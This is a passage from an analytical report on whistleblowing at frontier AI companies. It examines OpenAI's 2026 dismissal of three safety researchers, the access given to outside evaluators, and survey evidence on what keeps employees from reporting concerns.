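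A company's whistleblowing channel can also fall short of its policy. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. This is a single anonymous account, but if it's true, employees at that company couldn't even study the procedure without their managers knowing.

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR, which was conducting an independent inquiry. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had argued against new designs that could make models more capable but make the models' reasoning harder for people to follow.

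The fullest account of what happened is The Wall Street Journal's, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Balesni and colleagues write a proposal on keeping models monitorable; he shares a version with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher |
| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, reports on a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model |
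| September | OpenAI opens a leak inquiry; its security team questions the three researchers, among others, and asks the three to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI dismisses the three in simultaneous meetings; the Journal reports the dismissals |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI replies publicly |
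| 22 October | The Journal publishes its detailed account |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats send OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors, including METR |
| Early December | One assessor, Apollo Research, complains publicly about its access, and OpenAI disputes the complaint |

Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On some phones, they found that the chats were set to delete messages after a fixed time. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

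The next table compares OpenAI's account with Wang's. It also draws on Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, for OpenAI's side and on Wang's posts, as quoted by Financial Express, for hers.

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal chats | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak used it to talk to Greenblatt; disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Use agreed, seriousness disputed |
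| An executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Access agreed, alleged offence undisclosed |
| Confidential information | The three mishandled it outside company procedures | They never shared it with anyone outside the company | Disputed |
| Contact with outside safety groups | Many researchers work with such groups productively | Contact was within their jobs, and board members and executives knew of it | Whether they exceeded their mandate is disputed |
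| Reason for dismissal | A breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns | Their safety advocacy | Disputed |
| The information, the rule and the evidence | "A pattern of misconduct", without details | No written explanation | Undisclosed |

The researchers' reports of what OpenAI told them may be consistent. Korbak wrote on 8 October that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and later told the Journal that it was contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". Greenblatt was working for METR, so both descriptions could refer to the same Signal chats. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

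Wang's case is harder to connect to the leak. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and neither side has publicly tied that to the Astra story. Investigators looking for one offence often find another, and a company can't be expected to ignore it. But they will find more violations among the people they search closely than among everyone else, so it matters how OpenAI chose whom to search.

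OpenAI also says it found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". If so, the researchers' account leaves out something important, possibly because nobody told them about it. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a reasonable policy, and describing a leak in public could confirm what was leaked. Neither reason would prevent OpenAI from giving each researcher a written explanation in confidence.

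Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He was less certain after the Journal's account came out. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This is a serious possibility, since tired investigators under pressure to find a leaker could have mistaken ordinary caution for a sign of guilt without anyone wanting to silence a critic.

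OpenAI could also have had mixed motives, finding a real but minor breach and punishing it more severely because the researchers had become a nuisance. In that case, the researchers would have broken a rule but would have kept their jobs if they had been quieter.

### What has happened since

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. It hasn't done so, and on 16 November it announced pilot assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessments count in OpenAI's favour because no law required them.

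The access is narrower than Sam Altman promised in September, when he endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the assessors have no access to Slack, where much of OpenAI's internal discussion happens, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey.

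The terms that cover conversations matter most to a potential whistleblower. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo can discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees, and there must be a record of formal conversations. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

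These rules make it clearer what contact is permitted than it seems to have been during the Hugging Face inquiry. The researchers' letter described that inquiry as unprecedented and said OpenAI was developing internal policies as it went. But the record of a conversation could reveal who criticised the company, and an employee without authorisation may have to stay silent about confidential matters even when an assessor asks. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

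In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving his team the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo could make its complaint publicly without anyone at OpenAI losing their job.

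### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety. The Information reported that both were fired for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

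Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also written a memo about the company's security and refused to sign a staff letter calling for the board to resign. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays these claims but warns that they are one side of the story, and adds that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner made them. In both his account and the company's, he shared something with outsiders, but the accounts differ over whether it was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired.

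In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Neither account involves confidentiality. To cover her case, the companies' view has to be that they punish misconduct of any kind. That is reasonable, but it gives a hostile manager more possible grounds for punishing an employee.

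### Why a dismissal can deter whoever is right

Colleagues rarely know why someone lost her job, so they have to guess. Suppose the engineer's reasons to report come to 35, as before, and the loss of status is still 15. She puts the chance of retaliation at 0.15 and the harm it would do her at 100. The right side of the inequality is then 15 + 0.15 × 100 = 30, which is less than 35, so she is ready to report.

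Her company now dismisses an outspoken colleague without giving details. The engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the company had good grounds, in which case her estimate stays at 0.15. If the dismissal was a reprisal, she would raise her estimate to 0.30. The weighted average is 0.21, which brings the right side to 36. She therefore stays silent, even though she thinks the company was probably in the right.

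She might stay silent even if she believed the company. If nobody will say which rule her colleague broke, she can't be sure that she isn't breaking it too. A 6% chance of losing her job over an accidental breach would also raise the right side to 36. An honest punishment for a clear offence, such as selling a design to a competitor, wouldn't raise it, because she knows that she isn't doing that.

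Evidence that this has happened at OpenAI is limited. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he has an interest in the dispute and was passing on what others had told him. Mowshowitz observed shortly after the dismissals that nobody still at OpenAI had commented. Fear would explain their silence, but so would loyalty or respect for their colleagues' privacy. Anonymous staff surveys from before and after 1 October could show whether people had become less willing to speak, but OpenAI has published none.

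### Telling discipline from reprisal

Written grounds would help most if they quoted the rule as it stood when the researchers acted. OpenAI says that its policies were clear. According to the researchers' letter, Korbak believed that he was within the company's policies and norms, and Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. A dated copy of the policy, Balesni's messages to his managers and the version of the proposal that he sent to Greenblatt would do much to settle who is right about Balesni. OpenAI has said that Signal wasn't approved, but that doesn't establish whether any rule prohibited it. Because the messages were set to disappear, chats that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed a leak may no longer exist.

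The timing fits more than one explanation. The dismissals came a month after The Information's story and about a week after the phone inspections, as one would expect from a leak inquiry. They also came about a month after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. Koch and his co-authors stress that OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which promised independent evaluation, only two days before the dismissals. Balesni says he spent his last week at OpenAI asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating with auditors over access that Altman had already promised. So many events fell close together that a dismissal on almost any day that month would have looked suspicious. It would be more useful to know when OpenAI first suspected the three, and whether it then had any evidence against them beyond their views and their contacts.

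The best test of this view is probably whether companies punish critics and other employees alike for comparable breaches. According to Constantin, House Democrats wanted to know whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would be more revealing to ask who had broken the same rules and kept their jobs. OpenAI could cite Aschenbrenner's case as proof that it treats unauthorised sharing consistently, but he was also a critic, so his case can't show what happens to an employee who shares something similar and has never criticised the company.

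Even the full records might not show whether a company dismissed people for dissent or for breaching confidentiality. Suppose that 20 employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders, ten of them outspoken about safety and ten not, and that the company dismissed three, all outspoken. Choosing three at random would produce that result about 11% of the time. The dismissals would be grounds for suspicion, but someone would still have to read whatever messages survived to see whether those three had revealed more than the rest.

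## Which deterrent weighs most: evidence from employees who stayed silent

The first disagreement between the retaliation, status and futility views is over what keeps most employees quiet. Employees who saw a problem and said nothing can answer this better than whistleblowers, who spoke up despite whatever worried them. The silent employees' answers favour futility, but by a smaller margin than some published figures suggest.

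### The reasons silent employees give

One of the best sources is *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), a report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and studies how well the civil service works. The report compares surveys of federal employees from 1980 and 1983. In the 14 agencies that took part both times, 45% of respondents in 1980 said they had personally seen something illegal or wasteful in the past year, and 70% of those witnesses had not reported it to anyone. In 1983, only 25% said they had seen something, but 69% of them had not reported it.

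The board asked these people why they had stayed silent and let them choose more than one reason. In both years, 53% said they "did not think that anything would be done to correct the activity". The share who said reporting was too great a risk rose from 20% in 1980 to 37% in 1983. Only 324 people answered in 1983, compared with about 2,400 in 1980, but the 16-point gap between the two reasons in 1983 is still too large to be due to chance.

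Everyone who answered had a real incident in mind, which is rare in this research. However, witnesses most often named waste from a badly managed programme as the most serious problem they had seen, and the incidents were often not dangers.

Fear of retaliation grew between the two surveys, but the share of witnesses who kept quiet hardly changed. This is some evidence against fear being the main deterrent, because silence should then have grown too. However, frightened employees may have found another way to report, since the share of those reporting whose names stayed secret rose from 24% to 41%.

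The 1983 survey also offers some support for the retaliation view. Among witnesses with 30 or more years of service, many of whom could afford to retire, 42% reported, compared with 31% or less in every group with less service. The board took this as a sign that people report more when they depend less on their jobs. But managers may also listen more to someone with 30 years' experience, which would fit the futility view equally well.

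For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a university in a large city, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Of the 40, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. Twelve people feared being labelled a troublemaker, complainer or something similar, 11 feared damaging a relationship, 10 thought speaking up would be futile, and 9 feared retaliation. These counts differ by at most three people, so another 40 interviews could easily change their order. The most common factor was a person's own position, such as being new or junior, which 13 people mentioned.

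By 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board had changed its approach. For its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), about 42,000 federal employees imagined seeing wrongdoing "tomorrow" and rated how much each of 21 considerations would affect their decision to report it. Most were guessing, since only 11% had seen anything illegal or wasteful in the past year. Their most common concern was whether they had enough proof, followed by whether the problem was serious enough.

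The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) gives results from 12,000 employees in 16 countries. A quarter of them knew of misconduct in the past year, and about a third of those had not reported it. As many people cited doubts that their organisation would take corrective action as cited fear for their jobs (34% each), although the title mentions only fear. Nelson's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* gives the British figures as 42% for doubts and 40% for fear. That difference means little, because CIR Magazine's *Bullying and sexual harassment going unreported in the workplace* puts the British sample at 753, of whom about 136 would have known of misconduct, so two percentage points is at most three people.

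The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) draws on the group's latest global survey, which ran from August 2022 to January 2023. It reports that 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm when considering whether to report misconduct, and that 24% did not trust that their report would stay confidential. Its published list of reasons includes losing a job, retaliation and being called a snitch, but not the belief that reporting would change nothing, so it can't show whether fear is more common than that belief. Ethisphere (2024), a company that assesses corporate ethics, has data on more than two million employees, and lists both fear of retaliation and doubt that the company would take corrective action among the top reasons for not reporting.

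The table shows the reasons that bear most on the three views, with the most common first.

| Source | Who answered | Selected reasons |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 survey | About 2,400 federal employees who had not reported a problem | Nothing would be done (53%); too great a risk (20%); nothing could be done (20%); not important enough (12%) |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1983 survey | 324 federal employees who had not reported a problem | Nothing would be done (53%); too great a risk (37%); nothing could be done (13%); not important enough (1%) |
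| Milliken and colleagues | 40 employees, in interviews | Negative label (30%); damaged relationship (27.5%); futility (25%); retaliation (22.5%); harm to someone else (20%) |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 survey | About 42,000 federal employees, about a hypothetical case | Too little proof (74%); not serious enough (58%); nothing would be done (54%); relations with co-workers (41%); nothing could be done (41%); other retaliation (39%); suspension, demotion or dismissal (37%); seen as disloyal (32%) |
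| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 survey | Employees in 16 countries, about misconduct they had witnessed | No corrective action (34%); risk to job (34%) |

### Why the rankings differ

Some of the differences between the surveys come from how many options each gives for the same deterrent. The 2010 survey had one option for the belief that nothing would be done and at least eight for punishment: suspension, demotion or dismissal; a worse appraisal; a lost promotion; a lost award; lost training; fewer favours; less tolerance of small mistakes; and any other retaliation. Employees chose other retaliation most often, at 39%. If everyone who chose another punishment option also chose that one, 39% of employees were worried about punishment, well below the 54% who doubted that anyone would act. If different people chose different options, the share could be far higher. For example, if choosing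 other retaliation was unrelated to choosing suspension, demotion or dismissal, about 62% chose at least one of those two. The published percentages don't show how much the choices overlapped.

The board concluded from the 2010 survey that employees care more about whether their agency will act than about what might happen to them. It relied partly on a second question, about what would encourage people to report, where 90% rated it important that something would be done and 62% rated protection from reprisal important.

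The 62% is probably a mistake. According to the appendix, 59.3% called protection "very important" and only 2.5% "somewhat important". All the answers for protection add up to only 77%, while those for corrective action add up to 100%. In 1992, 23.8% chose "somewhat important" for protection. If the 2.5% should have been about 25.6%, the answers would add up to 100%, and 85% would have called protection very or somewhat important. That is close to the 90% for corrective action, and slightly more people called protection "very important" (59.3% to 57.4%). The 2010 survey therefore supports the futility view less than the board's summary suggests.

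Which deterrent weighs most probably also depends on how serious the problem is. In the engineer's inequality, doubling the chance of action from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 25 to the reasons for reporting a danger if stopping it is worth 100, but only 2.5 if stopping it is worth 10. The awkwardness of complaining could be much the same in both cases, so loss of status should weigh relatively more in everyday complaints, and futility more when the danger is grave. This fits the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, in which people most often kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or boss, or about how the organisation ran. Only one in five mentioned ethical or fairness issues.

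Everyday complaints are therefore a poor guide to which deterrent weighs most on an engineer who thinks a model could help someone attack a power grid. It doesn't follow that futility is the main deterrent for grave dangers, because an employer accused of something serious also has more reason to retaliate.

People may also find it easier to say that nobody would have listened, which blames the organisation, than to admit they were afraid. A frightened employee might even convince herself that reporting was pointless, to make her silence easier to accept. If so, the surveys overstate futility and understate fear. The wording of an interview can have the opposite effect. Milliken and colleagues asked whether people had ever felt that they "could not openly raise an issue". Someone who felt free to speak but saw no point in it might answer no, and her reason would never come up.

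The three views also leave out the most common concern in the 2010 survey, which was about proof. An employee may trust the recipient and have no fear of punishment, but still wonder whether she is right. The board points out that this worry is closely tied to futility, since a recipient is less likely to act on a report that the employee can't support. The engineer's concern is a judgement about how much testing would have been enough, so worry about proof could be the first thing that stops her.

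### What people say they would do and what they do

Hypothetical questions are a weak guide to how people behave. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* cites a 2020 Gallup survey in which nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it in future. Gallup also found that four in ten employees who knew of unethical behaviour had reported it.

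Gallup didn't track the same people across the two answers, and employees who encounter wrongdoing may work in worse places than those who only imagine it. But if the two groups are at all similar, more than half of the people who expect to report wrongdoing would not. They would be deterred by something they hadn't foreseen or had underestimated.

Some respondents to the 2010 federal survey had seen wrongdoing, so the survey allows a more direct comparison between what people say they would do and what they actually do. When Dungan and colleagues made this comparison in their work on loyalty, fear of reprisal predicted whether people said they would report wrongdoing, but not whether they had reported it. This is evidence against treating the high percentages for retaliation as a measure of how many people it silences. The same caution applies to the 54% who expected nothing to be done,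 because that figure comes from the same hypothetical question.

The 1980 and 1983 surveys avoid this problem by asking about incidents that people had actually kept quiet about, but they still depend on people knowing why they stayed silent. An employee can tick both futility and fear without knowing which one kept them from reporting, and a reason given by half of the non-reporters may have been decisive for only a few of them.

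### Whether the deterrents are separable

Employees often describe several deterrents as one experience. A woman at a financial services firm told Milliken and colleagues about someone who had raised an issue and been rebuffed by the boss. She concluded that she "wouldn't get anywhere and would only lose out in terms of being seen negatively", which combines futility with loss of status. A man who worked in information systems had raised a concern himself, and his managers told him to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He dropped the matter because he couldn't afford to risk his job. After one conversation, he knew they wouldn't act, had lost standing with them and feared dismissal.

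Milliken and colleagues also suggest how one loss leads to another. Once colleagues see an employee as a troublemaker, they trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get the cooperation her work depends on, which hurts her results and her chances of promotion. She suffers much of the harm that retaliation does, even if no manager decided to punish her. Her next report is also less likely to succeed, because people take her less seriously. Milliken and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It describes what their interviewees feared would happen, and they didn't follow anyone to see whether it did.

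The three deterrents may also have a common cause. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of workers in various industries, in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence. An employee who feels powerless has reason to expect that nobody will act on her report and that she can't defend herself afterwards.

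Suppose the engineer's manager could be one of two kinds, with the values in the table below. The value of stopping the harm stays at 100, the moral burden at 10 and the loss from retaliation at 100.

| | Receptive manager | Hostile manager |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of action | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Chance of retaliation | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Loss of status | 5 | 25 |

If the engineer thinks either kind of manager is equally likely, her reasons to report come to 37.5 and her reasons to stay quiet to 42.5, so she says nothing. If she raises the chance of a receptive manager to 60%, the totals become 42 and 36, and she reports. This one change in belief makes all three deterrents seem weaker to her. Before the change, she could have truthfully told a survey that she kept quiet because of futility, fear and her reputation, but there would have been no good answer to which was the main reason.

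The deterrents that employees report don't always rise and fall together. Between 1980 and 1983, the share of silent federal employees who cited risk rose by 17 points, while the share who thought nothing would be done stayed at 53%. If both answers reflected a single belief about managers, both should have risen. Changes in the questionnaire might explain part of the rise, but probably not why one answer nearly doubled while the other didn't change. The deterrents therefore seem to be distinct but overlapping. The 2010 answers fit this too: 54% cited doubts about action, 41% relations with co-workers and 39% other retaliation, so at least 17% of employees must have cited more than one of the three.

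Broad measures of workplace culture can't separate fear of retaliation from the belief that managers won't listen. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that in workplaces with a strong "speak-up culture", 82% of employees who observed misconduct reported it, compared with 61% where the culture was weak. But its index of culture combines whether employees fear retaliation with whether managers listen to them, so either could account for the difference.

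### Which view gains

The surveys best support the view that employees stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. In every survey in the table that asked about both, doubt that anyone would act was at least as common as any single fear of punishment. The strongest evidence comes from federal employees who had actually kept quiet, among whom this doubt was much more common. But the two were tied in the 2024 survey, and doubt may have ranked first in the 2010 survey because punishment was split into so many options. These results suggest that futility keeps at least as many people quiet as fear does when the problem is fairly ordinary, but this is much less certain for grave dangers.

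The surveys show that fear of retaliation isn't the obvious explanation for most silence, but they don't weaken the case for it much beyond that. At least a fifth of the people in every survey in the table cited some risk to themselves, 62% did in the global survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, and some who were afraid may have given another reason. The federal employees also had legal protection from reprisal, at least on paper, so the surveys that most favour futility as the explanation come from a workforce with somewhat less to fear.

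The evidence for the status view is mixed and thin. Concerns about colleagues came first in the interviews, where one or two more people cited them than cited futility, and they ranked slightly ahead of any single form of punishment in 2010. The link that Dungan and colleagues found between loyalty and silence also supports the view a little. No large survey here asked people who had kept quiet to choose between status, futility and punishment on equal terms.

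### A study that could settle the ranking

A better survey would be a cheap first step. Researchers could find employees who had seen a serious problem and told nobody who could act on it, then ask which deterrent mattered most, listing each as a separate option. They could also ask three separate questions about whether the employee would have reported the problem if sure of a proper investigation, if sure of keeping their job, or if sure that no colleague would find out. Someone who answers yes only to the first was probably held back by the belief that reporting would achieve nothing. The answers would still be employees' guesses about what they would have done.

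An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Large employers could randomly assign departments to one of four conditions. In the first, employers would promise anyone who reported a concern an investigation and a reasoned reply by a fixed date. In the second, an outside panel would have to approve any dismissal or demotion of someone who had reported. In the third, employers would conceal the names of those who reported from their colleagues, and in the fourth, they would change nothing. Researchers would measure what employees believed about action, punishment and status before and after the policies took effect, then compare the share of witnesses who reported across the four conditions.

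If the outside panel raised reporting more than the promised reply did, fear may have been the stronger deterrent, or employees may simply have trusted the panel and not believed the promise. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure how much each remedy changed the belief it was aimed at.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If 40% of witnesses normally report, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 385 witnesses in each condition. If 11% of employees see wrongdoing in a year, as in the 2010 federal survey, each condition would need roughly 3,500 employees. Distinguishing a remedy that raised reporting to 50% from one that raised it to 55% would take about four times as many, and still more because colleagues in the same department influence one another. Witnesses are also hard to count, since people who stay silent at work may stay silent in a survey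 too. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting errors that employees ought to notice, such as a falsified test record, and seeing who reported them. But they couldn't safely plant a grave danger, so ranking what deters people from reporting one would still depend partly on inference.

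## Whether evidence from other industries applies to AI developers

The surveys that favour futility as the explanation mostly covered federal employees or general workforces, and most of the 30 famous whistleblowers worked for large organisations unlike OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if these findings are correct, they may not apply to AI developers.

The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases, and the National Security Agency appears three times. The average whistleblower was 45 years old.

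OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller than that median, while Google, Microsoft and Meta are larger. In a small company, an engineer can more easily reach the people who decide on a launch, which should raise p, her estimate of the chance that someone acts. But her colleagues are also more likely to find out that she complained, which raises S, the loss of status. According to AIWI, xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025, so nobody in it could have stayed anonymous for long.

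Employees of AI developers are probably younger than 45 on average. This could make them bolder, because fewer have children to support, or more cautious, because they have more of their careers ahead of them.

The number of government cases matters more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and that private companies build most of the large models. Fear of retaliation should therefore deter AI engineers more than the federal employees in the surveys, although public-sector protections sometimes cover employees of companies that sell AI to the government.

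### Shares, pay and the next job

Some employees of AI developers hold most of their wealth in company shares, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested equity, but dismissed employees can still lose their unvested shares. In September 2026, The Irish Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to list on the stock market within a year. An engineer who expects to sell her first shares in nine months has a strong reason not to raise a safety concern before then.

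Demand for AI researchers works in the opposite direction. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's 2025 claim that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Altman was talking about a competitor, and such offers are a poor guide to what most engineers earn, but people who receive them wouldn't be out of work for long. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

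A new job replaces lost salary more easily than lost shares. Suppose that 80 of the 100 points the engineer would lose through retaliation are shares and 20 are salary. If she could find an equally well-paid job the next day, L would fall to 80. With a 0.3 chance of retaliation, her reasons to keep quiet would fall from 45 to 39, but her reasons to report are only 35, so she would still say nothing. If instead she had already sold the shares, L would be 20 and her reasons to keep quiet would fall to 21, so she would report.

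The only survey with figures for AI workers suggests that worries about both equity and future jobs deter them from raising concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the survey, which Movchan Agency conducted and published on its own blog. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting.

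These figures can't show whether fear keeps more people quiet than futility does, because the question already gave risk as the reason for silence. Someone who kept quiet because nobody would listen should have answered no. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers, and a doubt about a product's accuracy may have nothing to do with danger. The survey is some evidence that silence in meetings is common, but it doesn't establish that the rate at OpenAI or Anthropic is 82%.

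Employees who can easily find another job should have little reason to fear a blacklist. Outcomes varied among the six whistleblowers AIWI names. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and Shane Jones kept his job at Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski won both of the legal cases he brought after reporting safety problems at Tesla, but he received only about £10,000 and, AIWI reports, remains unemployed. Well-known researchers probably have less to fear from a blacklist than other employees.

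### Secrecy and dangers that break no law

At least 90% of the 30 famous whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing they reported. An AI company employee may see only part of a problem if the company keeps its teams' work separate. For example, the engineer can show that her own tests ended early, but she may not know whether another team ran the missing ones. Because she has less proof, she has reason to expect a report to achieve less.

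Secrecy also makes it easier to work out who reported a concern. If a news story contains a result that only eight people had seen, the company has only eight people to investigate. AIWI describes press reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify which employees had access to leaked information. The same tool could help the company find someone who leaked a safety warning.

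Companies differ in how strictly they separate teams. The loose access to code that OpenAI staff complained about is bad for security, but it gives an employee more evidence and makes her one of many possible sources of a disclosure. The intelligence sector, which accounts for 20% of the 30 cases, is probably the closest match for secrecy, but staff there have more reason to worry about prosecution than about losing shares.

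The type of danger may matter more than secrecy, because it affects how much time an employee has to report it. The most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%). In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where Beri and Baker knew when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years. Someone who watches a fraud for three years has time to collect documents and try reporting it to several recipients. The engineer may have only weeks before a launch to give a warning that could prevent it.

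AI-company employees also have weaker legal protection than employees in some other industries. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. It protects employees who report violations of any law, internally or to the government, but not those who report serious public safety risks that violate no law. SB 53 has since added protection for warnings of catastrophic risk, though Transformer notes that it defines "employees" more narrowly than an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

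A danger that breaks no law could strengthen all three deterrents. The company can punish the engineer with less legal risk, a regulator may have no rule to enforce, and her colleagues can reasonably think she is wrong. Beri and Baker add that an employee may struggle to judge whether a system is high-risk before anyone has used it.

### Work visas and belief in the mission

A foreign employee who is dismissed can lose her right to stay in the country. An engineer on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. A well-known researcher may find a sponsor within a week, but a junior engineer whose old employer won't recommend her may run out of time. Beri and Baker discuss visas only as something the government could offer to informants from other countries, so the claim that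 fear of losing a visa keeps AI employees quiet is an inference.

Belief in the company's mission could encourage employees either to stay silent or to report concerns. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, has said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports this, citing interviews published by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Someone who thinks this way risks losing influence by reporting, but the same belief should also raise M, the moral burden of keeping quiet.

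The table shows how each difference probably makes the deterrents stronger or weaker than in the older evidence. "Fair" means documents or survey answers from AI companies support the claim, "weak" means a few individual accounts support it, and "none" means it rests only on reasoning.

| Difference at AI developers | Retaliation | Loss of status | Futility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private employer | Stronger | Little change | Little change | Fair for the law, none for its effect on employees |
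| Large equity holdings | Stronger | Slightly stronger, as colleagues hold shares too | Little change | Fair |
| Easy re-employment | Weaker | Little change | Little change | Weak, and many AI workers fear a blacklist |
| Secrecy between teams | Stronger | Little change | Stronger | Weak |
| Dangers that break no law | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Fair for the law, weak for its effect on employees |
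| Work visas | Stronger | Little change | Little change | None |
| Belief in the mission | Little change | Stronger, but so is the duty to speak | Little change | Weak |

Five of the seven differences strengthen fear of retaliation and only one weakens it, so the general surveys probably understate how much fear matters at AI developers. Fear may still not matter more than futility there, because two of the differences also strengthen the sense of futility, and nobody has measured how large any of these effects are.

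### What AI insiders have reported

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees of frontier AI companies. In *Call on AI Companies*, it says many of them don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. They suspect that a report would be ineffective or would make their working lives harder, which supports both the futility and the retaliation views. AIWI doesn't say which suspicion was more common or how many people it interviewed.

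AIWI also had a stake in these findings, because it published them in its campaign for public whistleblowing policies. It says every insider it has spoken to supports publishing these policies. If that is accurate, employees who are content with the current arrangements may rarely talk to AIWI. To its credit, AIWI also says it has an "okay" impression of at least one company's system.

AIWI's collection of cases has similar limits. AIWI found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous sources. It invited the whistleblowers to review and endorse their case studies, but it didn't ask the companies for their side. Some of the named cases are only loosely related to frontier AI. Krupski's was about a car company, and Frances Haugen's was about Facebook's social media algorithms.

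One of the anonymous cases closely resembles the engineer's. In April 2025, insiders told journalists anonymously that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. They said that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month test, and that the company had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. Their anonymity, like that of the anonymous signatories of the Right to Warn letter, doesn't show whether they feared their managers or their colleagues more.

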